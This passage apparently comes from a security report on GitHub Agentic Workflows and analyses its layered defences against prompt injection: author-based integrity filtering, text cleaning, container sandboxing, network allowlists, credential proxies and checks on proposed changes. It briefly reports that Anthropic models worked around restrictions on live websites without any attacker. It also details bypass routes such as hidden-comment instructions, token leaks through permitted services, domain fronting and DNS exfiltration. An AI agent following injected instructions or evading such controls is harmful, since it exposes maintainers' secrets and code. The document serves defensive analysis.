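Some text reaches the agent by routes that the workflow file doesn't show. To keep issue text out of the maintainers' prompt, Wang and colleagues recommend passing the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates instructions from data a little better, but the agent still reads the text, and Daelman found that Claude could leak a token after fetching hostile text with its own tools. TaintAWI's sources are the event's text fields, so a workflow changed this way would probably produce no prompt-to-agent alert, even though a stranger could still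 get instructions to the agent. Config-file injection can also go unnoticed, because the workflow doesn't have to mention CLAUDE.md.

Checking one workflow can also underestimate how far an attack would spread. TaintAWI might well have flagged Cline's triage job, but it would have reported an agent with few permissions. The route to the publishing secrets went through the shared cache, and Wang and colleagues exclude cache poisoning from their study.

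## What is filtered out before the agent reads anything?

Even when an agent has to read strangers' issues, a project can limit who starts the run and which text reaches the agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this in four stages, none of which involves judging whether text is an attack. It checks who started the run, rejects pull requests from forks, and cleans the event's text. While the agent works, it also withholds some GitHub content based on who wrote or approved it, which GitHub calls integrity filtering.

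### Who may start a run

Each run begins with a short pre-activation job that checks the role of the person who triggered it. If that role isn't on the workflow's list, the job stops the run before the agent starts. By default, the list includes only people with write access or higher. Setting it to "all" admits anyone with a GitHub account, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*.

The role check covers events such as a new issue or pull request. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, an older guide, it skips scheduled runs and runs that follow another workflow. The check controls only who can start the agent, so an agent that goes through the day's issues every night still reads what strangers wrote.

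The person who triggers a run through a comment may not have written its text, for example when they edit someone else's comment. The system therefore checks comment events for a "confused deputy", a privileged program or account that an unprivileged person manages to use. A maintainer can relax this check for one harmless case, in which a human edits a bot's comment to tick a checkbox.

Maintainers can narrow access further by skipping runs started by people with a particular relationship to the project, requiring someone to approve each run, or limiting how often the agent runs. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, shows a cap of five runs within a sliding time window. Such limits also help against denial of wallet.

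In June, GitHub (2026) introduced similar controls for Actions workflows in general. Administrators can set in one place which people, roles and apps may trigger workflows and which events they may use. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before anyone enforces it.

### Pull requests from forks

The compiler adds a condition to workflows that run on pull requests, so they run only if the branch comes from the same repository. GitHub's *Triggers* explains that the condition compares the two repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a repository doesn't affect it. A pull request from an outsider's fork therefore doesn't start an agent, so no agent reads a doctored CLAUDE.md file on the fork's branch.

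A maintainer can admit one named fork, every fork under a particular owner, or all forks, though GitHub's *Fork Support* advises caution with the last option. The riskier `pull_request_target` event has the same default, but strict mode also rejects a setting that admits all forks for this event unless the maintainer turns on a separate feature with "dangerously" in its name. Agentic workflows don't run inside forks because the compiler adds a condition that skips every job there.

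Slash commands are comments that begin with an instruction, such as a request for a code review, and by default only people with write access can use them. GitHub's *Command Triggers* explains that a command on a pull request gives the agent access to the pull request's branch as well as the default branch. GitHub describes the fork check only for pull request events, so a maintainer's command on an outsider's pull request may well let the agent read the outsider's files. In that case, the safeguard is the maintainer's judgement instead of an automatic block.

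### Cleaning the event's text

If the run passes these checks, an activation job prepares the text of the event. For an issue or pull request, this is the title and body, and for a comment it is the comment's body. GitHub lists the following changes:

| In the original text | In the cleaned text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of a user | The name, formatted as code | Avoids notifying that person |
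| Phrase that marks another issue as fixed | The phrase, formatted as code | Avoids linking the issues automatically |
| HTML or XML tag | The tag, with parentheses for angle brackets | Stops the tag working as markup |
| Link | Unchanged if it uses HTTPS and a trusted domain, otherwise "(redacted)" | Limits leaks through links |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | Standard characters | Prevents visual spoofing |
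| Terminal control codes | Nothing | Prevents manipulation of a terminal |
| Text over 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines | A shortened version | Limits size |

The trusted domains for links come from the workflow's network setting, with GitHub's own domains included by default. When a maintainer allows the agent to contact another site, the cleaning also leaves links to that site in place.

Most of these changes prevent side effects that could occur if the agent repeated the text in its own comment. They do little against prompt injection, because an instruction in ordinary English needs no tag, link or control code and passes through unchanged. GitHub's *ChatOps* therefore tells workflow authors to treat user-provided content as untrusted, even though its example uses the cleaned text.

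The cleaning also depends on how the maintainer writes the agent's prompt. GitHub provides the cleaned text as a value the maintainer can insert into the prompt, but according to GitHub's *Templating*, the compiler also permits raw event fields. GitHub discourages using the raw title and body. A maintainer who uses them gives the agent the original text, with none of the changes in the table.

### Hidden comments

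All 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected used hidden text, so the way the cleaning handles HTML comments matters. In GitHub's example of tag conversion, the cleaned comment keeps every word and only the angle brackets change to parentheses, so the agent still receives the hidden instruction. The conversion does help people, because GitHub saves each run's prompt and a maintainer who reads it later can see text that the issue page didn't display.

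GitHub says it completely removes HTML comments from extra instructions that a workflow imports from files or web addresses when it runs. Maintainers choose those sources, so the rule doesn't apply to a stranger's issue. An older generated workflow on a server run by Libre-Chip also contains code to remove XML comments, with a note that the aim is to prevent hidden content, but that code appears to process what the agent wants to post rather than what it reads. The software may have changed since, but according to GitHub's current description, hidden comments in an issue reach the agent in converted form.

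### Levels of trust

An agent usually reads more than the text of the event. To find duplicates, the labeller might search hundreds of older issues, each with its own author. These requests go through the MCP gateway, which, according to GitHub, gives each returned item an integrity level and removes any item below the workflow's minimum. The agent receives only the remaining items, and the gateway logs each removal for maintainers to inspect. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that the same policy applies when the agent uses GitHub's command-line program.

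The level depends mainly on the author association, GitHub's label for a person's relationship to a repository.

| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by the owner, members or collaborators; pull requests from a branch of the same public repository; items by recognised bots and listed trusted users; everything in a private repository |
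| unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including items by people with no previous connection to the project |
| blocked | Items by users on the project's block list |

The filter admits content at the minimum level or above. Maintainers can set the minimum to any of the first four levels but not to "blocked", so no setting lets a blocked user's content through.

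GitHub distinguishes a first-time contributor, who is new to the project and counts as "unapproved", from a first-timer, who hasn't contributed to any project on GitHub and counts as "none". A workflow set to "unapproved" can therefore read text by someone the maintainers have never dealt with.

Maintainers can also make exceptions for particular people and items. The gateway starts with the level in the table and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

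1. If the author is on the block list, the item becomes "blocked".
2. If the item has a refusal label, which the project has chosen to mean "keep this from agents", it drops to "none".
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item rises to "approved", unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to "approved", unless it is already higher.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its starting level.

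### Five items at the "approved" setting

Suppose an agent in a public repository requests five items, and the workflow's minimum is "approved". One item comes from a contractor. GitHub classes the contractor as a contributor, but the maintainers have listed them as trusted.

| Item | Starting level | Rule applied | Final level | Reaches the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's comment | approved | 5 | approved | Yes |
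| Stranger's issue with an approval label | none | 4 | approved | Yes |
| Trusted contractor's issue with a refusal label | unapproved | 2 | none | No |
| Blocked user's issue with an approval label | none | 1 | blocked | No |
| Outsider's merged pull request | merged | 5 | merged | Yes |

The contractor's place on the trusted list makes no difference here, because the gateway checks the refusal label first. If the minimum were set to "merged", the agent would no longer receive the member's comment, only the outsider's pull request.

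With the minimum level set to "none", the triage agent would receive everything except the blocked user's issue. It would receive the contractor's issue despite the refusal label. That label is meant to keep an issue away from agents, but it only lowers the issue to "none", which still meets the minimum.

Maintainers can also turn on a feature that treats emoji reactions as votes. By default, a thumbs-up or heart raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". If an item has both kinds, the negative one wins. Reactions are useful for individual comments, which can't carry labels. GitHub's order of rules includes refusal labels but leaves out reactions, while GitHub Next's includes reactions but leaves out refusal labels, so it's unclear which wins when an item has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up.

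A reaction counts only if the person who gave it has a high enough level, by default owner, member or collaborator. The approval label counts whoever attached it, so an injection that made the labelling agent attach it could open the issue to every agent that relies on that label. Some attackers already target triage agents' decisions, as the planted note in Microsoft's repository shows. Partly to prevent this kind of manipulation, GitHub lets maintainers list the labels an agent may or may not attach, and the approval label belongs on the forbidden list.

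### Does the filter cover the text that started the run?

GitHub's descriptions differ on whether the filter covers the event's text. GitHub tells maintainers that the system removes untrusted authors' content before it assembles the agent's context, and that content would seem to include the event's text. GitHub's more detailed reference places the filter at the gateway, where it acts on the results of tool calls. But GitHub Actions delivers the event's text with the event, not through a tool call, and the activation job cleans it before the gateway starts.

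The filter therefore almost certainly doesn't cover the event's text, although GitHub doesn't state this outright. For that text, the role check is the only protection based on who wrote it. If the maintainer opens the labeller to everyone and inserts the cleaned text into its prompt, a stranger's issue reaches the model even with the minimum set to "approved".

If the prompt instead contains only the issue's number, as Wang and colleagues recommend, the agent must fetch the issue through the gateway. When the minimum is "approved", the gateway withholds the issue because a stranger wrote it. The labeller would then have nothing to label, so its maintainer would have to lower the minimum. Fetching also seems to bypass the cleaning, which GitHub describes only for text that comes with the event. The author filter covers only what the agent looks up.

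Because of the same division, a maintainer who types a slash command under a stranger's issue can start a run in which the agent can't read that issue. The run starts because the maintainer has write access, and the event's text is the maintainer's own comment. But the agent has to look up the issue separately, and by default the gateway withholds it until the maintainer vouches for it by adding an approval label or, if that feature is on, a reaction.

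### Defaults, and the steps before the agent

In a public repository, the minimum level is "approved" unless the maintainer chooses another. GitHub applies this default when the workflow runs, so it also covers workflows written by people who don't know about the setting. The protection used to be narrower. GitHub's older guide, *Security Best Practices*, describes a "lockdown" mode that showed the agent only items by people with push access. This mode turned on automatically in public repositories only if the project had supplied its own token for reading GitHub.

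Private repositories have no filter by default. Setting the minimum to "approved" wouldn't exclude anyone, since everything in a private repository already counts as approved. To filter anything out, a maintainer would have to require "merged", block particular users or use refusal labels. The assumption is that only insiders can write in a private repository, which is wrong if a program copies in messages from customers or other outsiders.

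Some workflows also run ordinary scripts before the agent starts, for example to download a list of issues to a file for the agent. These scripts don't use the gateway as the agent does. If the maintainer has set a minimum level, the compiler adds a proxy that filters what the scripts fetch with GitHub's command-line program. But GitHub notes that this proxy applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. It doesn't apply the settings for blocked users, trusted users, approval labels or refusal labels, because the system works those out after the proxy has started.

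This can make the scripts' filter too strict or too loose. In the example above, a script would miss the stranger's issue because the approval label wouldn't count. A filter that is too loose is more dangerous. Suppose a project blocks a member's account after someone steals the password. The agent can no longer look up that account's comments, but a script can still fetch them at "approved" and save them where the agent will read them.

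Projects that rely on the automatic public default may have no filter on their setup scripts. The compiler adds the proxy only when the workflow file sets a minimum level, and the default isn't applied until the run. Maintainers who use setup scripts should therefore write the level into the file, even if it matches the default. They can switch off the proxy for scripts that need unfiltered access without changing the agent's own filter.

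### The information-flow model

Integrity filtering builds on decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking where data came from and restricting where it can go. In GitHub Next's version, every item and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags. The *secrecy* label records which restricted sources the data came from, such as a particular private repository. The *integrity* label records how far the data can be trusted.

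An agent may read an item only if both of these conditions hold:

- secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent), so the agent is cleared for every restricted source behind the item.
- integrity(item) ⊇ minimum integrity(agent), so the item has every mark of trust that the agent requires.

The trust levels fit this scheme if each level includes the tags of the levels below it. An approved item would then have the tags "none", "unapproved" and "approved", and a merged item would have those three and "merged". An agent that requires the first three tags can read both items. A stranger's issue has only the tag "none", so the agent can't read it.

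Both conditions reverse for writing. The destination's secrecy label must contain all of the agent's secrecy tags, and its integrity label can't contain any tag that the agent's integrity label lacks. For example, an agent that has read a private repository has that repository's tag in its secrecy label. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so the rule would forbid the agent to write to it.

GitHub Next divides the work between two components. A *guard* contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags, for instance by giving a collaborator's review comment the "approved" tag. A small *reference monitor* then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, developers would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged. Neither component uses a language model, so an attacker can't get past them by wording a request persuasively.

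The current system enforces only part of this model. It tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet use them to block writes. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering therefore can't prevent leaks between repositories, which GitLost made a practical concern.

### Honest strangers and compromised insiders

GitHub Next chose to filter by author because filtering by content becomes a "cat-and-mouse game". Attackers can rephrase an instruction, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and a stricter filter starts to reject legitimate posts. An author's relationship to the project is much harder to fake. Most of the accounts behind the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found were well established, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them, while a rule requiring project membership would not depend on account age.

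The drawback is that the filter treats an honest stranger just like an attacker. This happened in GitHub's own triage workflows, according to the *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), an automated-looking summary from 1 April. In several scheduled workflows, agents whose job was to sort the community's issues kept finding ones they weren't allowed to read. Listing issues produced 341 filtered events, or 78% of the total, and searching them produced another 85. Each removal by the gateway counts as an event, so one issue can be counted many times.

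GitHub's advice for such agents is not entirely consistent. GitHub recommends a minimum of "none" for triage that has to include everyone, but "unapproved" for Repo Assist, a ready-made triage workflow that it also describes as seeing all incoming content. At "unapproved", Repo Assist would miss issues from people with no previous connection to the project, who may well be reporting their first bug.

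Using two agents is safer. One reads everything but can only label or comment. The other can propose code changes but reads only approved content, and a maintainer decides which issues to pass to it. Outsiders' reports still get read without their text directly influencing code, but maintainers have to do some of the work that the project wanted to automate.

The filter also approves the wrong text when the listed author didn't choose the words. In the Kings_Herald case, a filter of this kind would have checked the trust status of the bot that filed the issue, not of the user who asked for the backdoor. If the bot was trusted, the request would have passed as approved content.

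GitHub Next concedes that malicious comments from a compromised maintainer account would still count as approved, and relies on the sandbox, the firewall and safe outputs to limit the damage. In July, after a series of attacks with stolen credentials, GitHub (2026) began to hold suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. A stolen token alone isn't enough to give that approval, though an intruder who controls a maintainer's logged-in browser might be able to.

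## What do the sandbox and the network allowlist prevent?

The agent may follow a hostile instruction that gets past the role check and the author filter, so GitHub Agentic Workflows limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read. It keeps the model and GitHub credentials in containers that the agent can't enter, and it blocks connections to domains that aren't on the workflow's list. Neither measure stops data from leaving through a service that the agent is allowed to use.

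On a developer's own computer, an agent can ask a person before each risky step. Claude Code used to rely on this, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and gave each one less attention as the requests increased. In a CI pipeline, there is usually nobody to ask. Firmer limits are needed for the agent's own behavior as well as for outside attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions on live websites with no attacker involved.

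### What the agent can see on the runner

The agent runs in a container, a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files and network. The container shares the runner's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel isolates the container, so even an attacker who controls all of it shouldn't be able to read another component's memory. According to GitHub, an attacker could break that isolation only through a flaw in the software that GitHub's threat model trusts, in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the hardware.

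An empty container would be easy to secure, but a coding agent needs the compilers, interpreters and build tools that earlier steps installed on the runner. Installing them again inside the container would repeat that work and require more domains on the allowlist.

In the design GitHub describes, the system mounts the runner's whole file system read-only inside the container and hides selected paths by covering them with empty folders. It then starts the agent in a chroot jail, so the agent can see only this altered file system.

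According to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, the agent can read and write files in the home folder, the temporary folder and the workspace, which contains the repository's files. It can run the system's programs but not change them. It can't see the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, the software that runs the containers. An agent with access to the socket could start a new container with fewer restrictions.

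The home folder is a weak point because developers' tools often keep login keys and cloud credentials there. GitHub's descriptions differ on how well the system protects them. The design with empty folders could hide these files, but GitHub doesn't list the paths it covers. According to GitHub's security guide to the firewall, which may describe an earlier version, file access is "unrestricted" and the agent can read the keys and credentials. The guide describes the firewall as a control on network connections only and leaves file protection to other measures.

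The descriptions also conflict on environment variables, where workflows often keep secrets. According to GitHub's account of the overall architecture, the container imports only some of them, such as the user's name and the list of folders that hold programs, but the sandbox documentation says it imports them all. The firewall guide recommends storing secrets in environment variables rather than files, but this offers little protection if every variable reaches the agent. It is safer to keep any credential the agent doesn't need out of its job.

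### How web traffic reaches the proxy

The agent's container has no direct route to the internet. GitHub puts it on a private network with a second container that runs Squid, a web proxy. A proxy makes connections for other programs and can refuse to make them.

A setting normally directs programs to a proxy, but a hijacked agent could ignore it, so rules in the agent's container redirect web traffic to Squid regardless of a program's settings. Once the rules are in place, and before the agent starts, the container gives up the privilege needed to change them.

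A second set of rules, on the runner, covers everything on the private network, including any containers the agent starts. These rules allow traffic to Squid and lookups to trusted DNS servers, which translate domain names into network addresses, and drop all other traffic. They also block SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, even to a domain on the allowlist.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a JavaScript project, and the workflow allows npm's domains. When the agent installs a package, the following happens:

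1. The rules in the container redirect the connection to Squid.
2. Squid reads the name of the destination. For an encrypted connection, it takes the name from the opening message, which isn't encrypted.
3. Squid checks the name against the list of blocked domains, then against the allowlist.
4. It finds npm's registry on the allowlist, connects to it, and passes the encrypted traffic in both directions.

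By default, Squid doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the domain and port but not the full URL, the data the agent sends or the package it receives.

Now suppose a planted instruction makes the agent try to send a token to the attacker's server. The first two steps are the same. In the third, Squid finds the domain on neither list, refuses the connection and logs the attempt. The token doesn't leave the runner by this route, even though the agent followed the instruction.

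Data could also leak through DNS, because a lookup can carry data in the domain name. GitHub limits lookups to trusted servers, which are Google's by default. This blocks lookups sent directly to an attacker's server, but not every leak through DNS.

Most faults in this arrangement block traffic rather than release it. If Squid crashes, the agent's connections time out. If the redirection rules fail to load, the runner's rules drop the direct traffic. GitHub identifies one failure that would open the network, in which someone with root access (full administrator rights) on the runner deletes the runner's rules. GitHub accepts this risk partly because such an intruder could already read secrets and change code. It also points out that each of its runners lasts for one job, and every job sets up the rules again. That argument is weaker for a project that runs jobs on its own permanent machine,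 because an intruder could leave other changes behind.

### Ready-made lists of domains

A maintainer can list individual domains or use the ready-made bundles described in GitHub's *Network Permissions*. The basic bundle covers certificate services, JSON schemas (definitions of data formats), Ubuntu, common package mirrors and some Microsoft sources. Other bundles cover a programming language's package registries, container registries such as Docker Hub, or GitHub's own domains. An empty network setting denies all access. Each model provider's software also has a built-in list of domains it needs to log in and run.

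Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. A maintainer can block a particular subdomain, for example to allow a company's public site but not its internal one, and a block always overrides a permission.

Following the compiler's advice sometimes makes the allowlist longer than necessary. In strict mode, if a maintainer lists only the domain of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, the compiler gives a warning and recommends the Python bundle. GitHub recommends the bundle so that maintainers don't have to keep track of each domain. But the bundle also covers Conda, another source of packages, so using it in a project that needs only PyPI lets the agent reach destinations it doesn't need. Maintainers can ignore the warning, since it doesn't stop the workflow.

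### Credentials the agent never holds

In an ordinary workflow, the API key for the model would be stored in an environment variable alongside the agent. GitHub puts it in a separate container called the API proxy. The agent's software sends requests to the proxy without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. A hijacked agent would not find the key by searching its own container. GitHub provides this separation only for agents whose software supports it.

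The agent can't read the key, but it can still use it through the API proxy. GitHub warns maintainers not to treat the proxy as a check on who is calling, because other code in the agent's container can send requests through it too. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore spend the project's money during the run, but can't steal the key for later use. Rojas gives a default spending cap of 1,000 AI credits, or $10, per run, and the agent's job times out after 20 minutes unless the maintainer changes the setting.

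The MCP gateway keeps tool credentials away from the agent in much the same way. When the agent asks a GitHub tool for the text of an issue, the request goes through Squid to the gateway, whose address has to be on the allowlist. The gateway starts GitHub's MCP server in a separate container and supplies the GitHub token there, so the token never enters the agent's container. The server fetches the issue, the gateway applies the integrity filter, and the agent receives the text if the filter allows it.

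The gateway also restricts which tools the agent can call. A workflow might let the agent read issues and search code but not delete a repository. The GitHub server is read-only in this design, so any change has to go through safe outputs.

MCP servers can be malicious or faulty. Each runs in a separate container, so an attacker who takes over one can't read the memory of another. A server that the maintainer adds can also have its own list of permitted domains.

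These protections don't limit what a credential can do when the gateway uses it on the agent's behalf. If the token can read a company's private repositories, and the workflow's settings allow those reads, a hijacked agent can request their contents without seeing the token. GitHub treats each token's access as part of the configuration, and the sandbox can't correct a token that has been given too much access.

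The table shows what each part of the containment prevents if an attacker fully controls the agent, and what could defeat it according to GitHub's descriptions.

| Part | What it prevents | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | Reading or altering the memory of other components | A flaw in the container runtime, kernel, hypervisor or hardware |
| Restricted view of files | Changing the runner's programs or taking control of Docker | Credentials left where the agent can read them |
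| Squid and the firewall rules | Connecting to unlisted domains | Root access on the runner, a flaw in the firewall, or too broad a list |
| API proxy | Taking the model's key | A breakdown of the isolation between containers |
| MCP gateway | Taking tool credentials or calling forbidden tools | A flaw in the gateway, overly broad tool settings, or a token with too much access |

Maintainers have little control over flaws in the software or hardware, but they do choose the allowed domains, the tools and the access each token has. A mistake in any of these choices can leave an opening even when every container works as designed.

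### Leaks through permitted services

An allowlist limits which services an agent can connect to, but not what data it can send them. An attacker can therefore get data out through any permitted service that accepts it from the agent and lets the attacker read it. Comment and Control showed that this works with GitHub, where agents posted their credentials as comments.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a hijacked agent could propose a comment that contains private data. The agent's firewall doesn't cover the separate job that posts the comment, so only the checks on proposed changes can stop the leak.

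Other permitted services raise the same problem. People upload files to a package registry as well as download them, and a rule that allows the registry's domain allows both, because Squid checks only the destination's name. Keeping the project's credentials away from the agent helps, because the agent then can't upload anything through the project's accounts. But some services accept data from anyone, and an attacker may want the project's code or private issues even if the agent has no credentials to leak.

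Each domain added to the allowlist gives the project another service to worry about, along with all its subdomains. Web pages and package descriptions can contain planted instructions just as issues can, so a new domain may also expose the agent to text that never went through the checks on issues and comments. The firewall blocks malicious downloads from unlisted sites, but not malicious packages from a permitted registry.

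Domain fronting can get a connection past an allowlist that checks only the destination's name. It works because many websites share the servers of a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of sites close to their visitors. A connection can name a permitted site in its unencrypted opening message and then reach a different site on the same network. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running coding agents more safely, lists domain fronting among the attacks that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't stop, because the sandbox's proxy relies on the name in the opening message. GitHub's proxy uses the same information by default, so it presumably has the same weakness.

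If maintainers let the proxy decrypt traffic, it can allow particular URLs on a site, such as one organisation's repositories, and refuse the rest. The firewall creates a new certificate authority for each run, which lets the proxy, Squid, impersonate the destination. Only the agent's container trusts this authority. It is valid for at most a day, and the firewall deletes its private key when the run ends.

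When Squid decrypts traffic, it can read everything the agent sends and receives, and programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. GitHub recommends decryption only for projects that need control over individual addresses. It considered using mitmproxy, a tool that could have looked for stolen data inside encrypted requests, but chose Squid so that the default setup would preserve encryption and not disrupt programs. Even with decryption turned on, the agent can send data out through a permitted address that accepts its posts.

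### Micro-VMs

Some tasks can't run in a container with a hidden Docker socket. For example, a project's tests may need to start a database in a separate container. *Running AI agents in GitHub Actions with Docker Sandboxes* (Docker, 2026) describes an option that GitHub Agentic Workflows added for such tasks in July 2026. The agent runs in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, file system, network and private copy of Docker.

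The agent can have full administrator rights inside the micro-VM without controlling Docker on the runner. An ordinary container shares the runner's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel might let an attacker escape. An attacker in a micro-VM would also have to get past the boundary between the virtual machine and the runner. The micro-VM and the runner still share the folder that holds the repository's files.

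Docker tested an agent in a micro-VM on a small Java program with a planted bug, which let people register the same email address twice by changing its capitalization. The agent started a test database, wrote a test that exposed the bug, fixed it and prepared a draft pull request. The run took 11 minutes and 16 seconds on a standard GitHub runner. The trial shows that the agent could do useful work in the micro-VM, but nobody attacked it, so the trial doesn't show whether the micro-VM would contain a hijacked agent.

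A stronger sandbox also doesn't change what the allowlist permits. Docker's example let the agent contact GitHub, container registries and Java package sites, in addition to the basic bundle. The setup also required the project to store and protect two more credentials, a Docker username and an access token, as secrets.

Rojas reports that the October release supports two other kinds of micro-VM, Cloud Hypervisor and NVX. The release also added "enclaves", which are designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

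### Logs at the boundaries

GitHub records what passes between the components so maintainers can work out afterwards what an agent did. The firewall logs each connection's destination and whether it allowed the connection. The API proxy logs details of model requests and replies, and the gateway and MCP servers log tool calls. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables.

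After an attack, records made outside the container are more reliable than those made inside it, since an intruder who controls the container might be able to interfere with the latter. However, unless the proxy decrypts traffic, the firewall's log can show that the agent contacted a package registry but not whether it downloaded a package or uploaded a private file. A refused connection to an unknown domain is easier to interpret and can alert maintainers to a failed injection.

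Logs can leak credentials because the system saves them as files that people can download. Before the upload, a separate step searches the files for the workflow's secrets and replaces all but the first three characters of each with asterisks. This step runs even if the job has failed. It looks for exact matches, so it would miss a secret that the agent had encoded. The attacker who targeted Gemini CLI in July tried to exploit the same limitation in GitHub's ordinary log masking. Maintainers can add masking steps, for instance to remove a password that isn't stored as a workflow secret.

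The components that log requests can also block those that break a rule. GitHub planned the logging partly for this purpose, and the gateway's integrity filter is one result.

### How other agents' defaults compare

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests on its own, also has a firewall and a recommended allowlist, both on by default. According to GitHub's configuration instructions, the allowlist covers the main package and container registries, operating-system packages, certificate authorities and sites for downloading test browsers. The agent can always reach the hosts it uses to work with GitHub. Administrators can allow whole domains or only particular addresses, and an organisation can stop individual projects from adding their own entries.

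The Copilot agent's firewall covers less than the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows. It applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub let MCP traffic bypass it to balance security with usability. A hijacked Copilot agent could reach the internet through an MCP server that has network access, even if the firewall blocks its shell commands. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, MCP traffic has to go through the gateway, and the servers' own connections have separate limits.

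GitHub warns that the Copilot firewall isn't a complete security solution and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a note to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, which is more visible to maintainers than a log file. By default, Copilot also doesn't receive the project's CI secrets or files from outside the current repository, so it has less to leak.

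Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users who follow Apache Magpie's guide turn it on in the settings. The Claude Code action runs the same program, so a project that wants the sandbox in its CI pipeline probably has to enable it there too. The sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but the agent's file-reading tool can still show the model any secret stored in the project. Apache Magpie also uses a small script to remove credentials from the environment before Claude Code starts, because the commands would otherwise inherit them.

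The Codex action removes administrator rights by default. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to read other programs' memory or change the machine's network rules, but it doesn't restrict where the agent can connect. An agent with administrator rights could cause the one failure that opens GitHub's own firewall. Built-in sandboxes have become common in coding tools that run on a developer's computer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, finds them in Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but cautions that a list of domains doesn't control content.

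GitLab, a competing code-hosting and CI service, gives projects less choice. Its *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a default list of permitted domains that users can't change. GitLab's sandbox also passes on only the environment variables that the agent and Git need, whereas GitHub's sandbox documentation describes passing on all of them. GitLab's restriction protects projects whose maintainers forget that a variable contains a secret.

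In the PromptPwnd tests, Google's Gemini CLI agent leaked credentials by writing them into a GitHub issue. A network allowlist wouldn't have prevented that unless it had blocked the agent's access to GitHub.

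## How are the agent's proposed changes checked before they take effect?

The agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can only request changes, which a separate job carries out after the agent has finished. Before that happens, fixed rules limit what each request can do, and a second model looks for signs of an attack. GitHub used to describe the model's check as a barrier, but by default the check now lets suspicious changes through with a warning.

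### Filing a request

To mark an issue as a bug, the labelling agent calls a tool for adding labels, just as it would call a tool for searching old issues. A small server handles the call in its own container, without access to GitHub's API. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the server checks the request against a schema and, if the request matches, adds it as a line to a file.

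GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent then receives an identifier, which confirms only that the server has recorded the request. If the request is invalid, the agent gets an error message and can try again. The server also refuses comments that are just an obvious placeholder, such as "test".

When the agent finishes, the system saves the file as an *artifact*, which GitHub Actions stores for later jobs to download. The specification forbids passing requests in any other way, such as through environment variables or a shared folder. Artifacts leave a record and make tampering easier to notice.

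A job with write permission later downloads the file, cleans the text, enforces the limits and makes the changes. The agent never has access to this job's token. The specification also calls for the narrowest possible permissions, so a job that only labels issues shouldn't be able to push code. But GitHub's settings reference describes one job that handles most kinds of request, so a workflow that allows both comments and pull requests presumably gives that job both permissions.

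In the PromptPwnd tests, a planted instruction could make Google's triage agent publish a credential immediately. Under GitHub's design, the same instruction would produce only a request to publish it, which the system could refuse.

### What the fixed rules allow

The maintainer lists the permitted kinds of change in the workflow's header, and the system GitHub describes blocks any other kind before it reaches GitHub's interface. For example, if the header lists only labels, a hijacked labelling agent can't open a pull request. If the header lists nothing, the agent can still open one issue, with a label and title prefix that identify the workflow.

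Each kind of change also has a limit per run, which the maintainer can usually adjust. These are some of the defaults:

| Proposed change | Default limit per run |
|---|---|
| Open an issue | 1 |
| Post a comment | 1, with up to 50 links |
| Open a pull request | 1 |
| Add labels | 5 requests, with up to 10 labels each |
| Add reviewers to a pull request | 3 |
| Start other workflows | 3 |
| Close pull requests | 10 |
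| Report code-scanning alerts | No limit |

The rules also restrict where the agent can make changes. By default, it can comment on or label only the issue or pull request that started the run. The maintainer can choose a different fixed target or let the agent pick one. Google's official triage example had no such check.

If the maintainer lists both permitted and forbidden labels, the system checks the forbidden ones first, so it refuses a label that matches both lists. The lists can contain patterns, which helps when a project has hundreds of labels and a few of them start other workflows. The system also rejects labels that don't yet exist, unless the maintainer allows the agent to create them.

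The write job then cleans the text by removing suspicious links and patterns that look like credentials, and it limits how many people a post can notify. It also deletes HTML comments from the agent's posts, so a hijacked agent can't use them to leave hidden instructions for the next agent that reads the discussion. The cleaning step for incoming issues only makes such comments visible.

An agent can attach a file to a new issue by giving the file's path. If the write job opened that path itself, it might expose its own files, so the server beside the agent reads the file and puts the contents in the request. The server rejects symbolic links, which point to other files, and files in folders that commonly hold credentials.

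None of these rules requires a person to approve the change. GitHub warns that some outputs can publish text or merge pull requests automatically, although merging is experimental and has further conditions. Another output approves a workflow run that is waiting for permission to start, so enabling it gives the agent part of a decision that GitHub otherwise reserves for people. Maintainers can try the agent in *staged mode*, which shows the proposed changes without making them.

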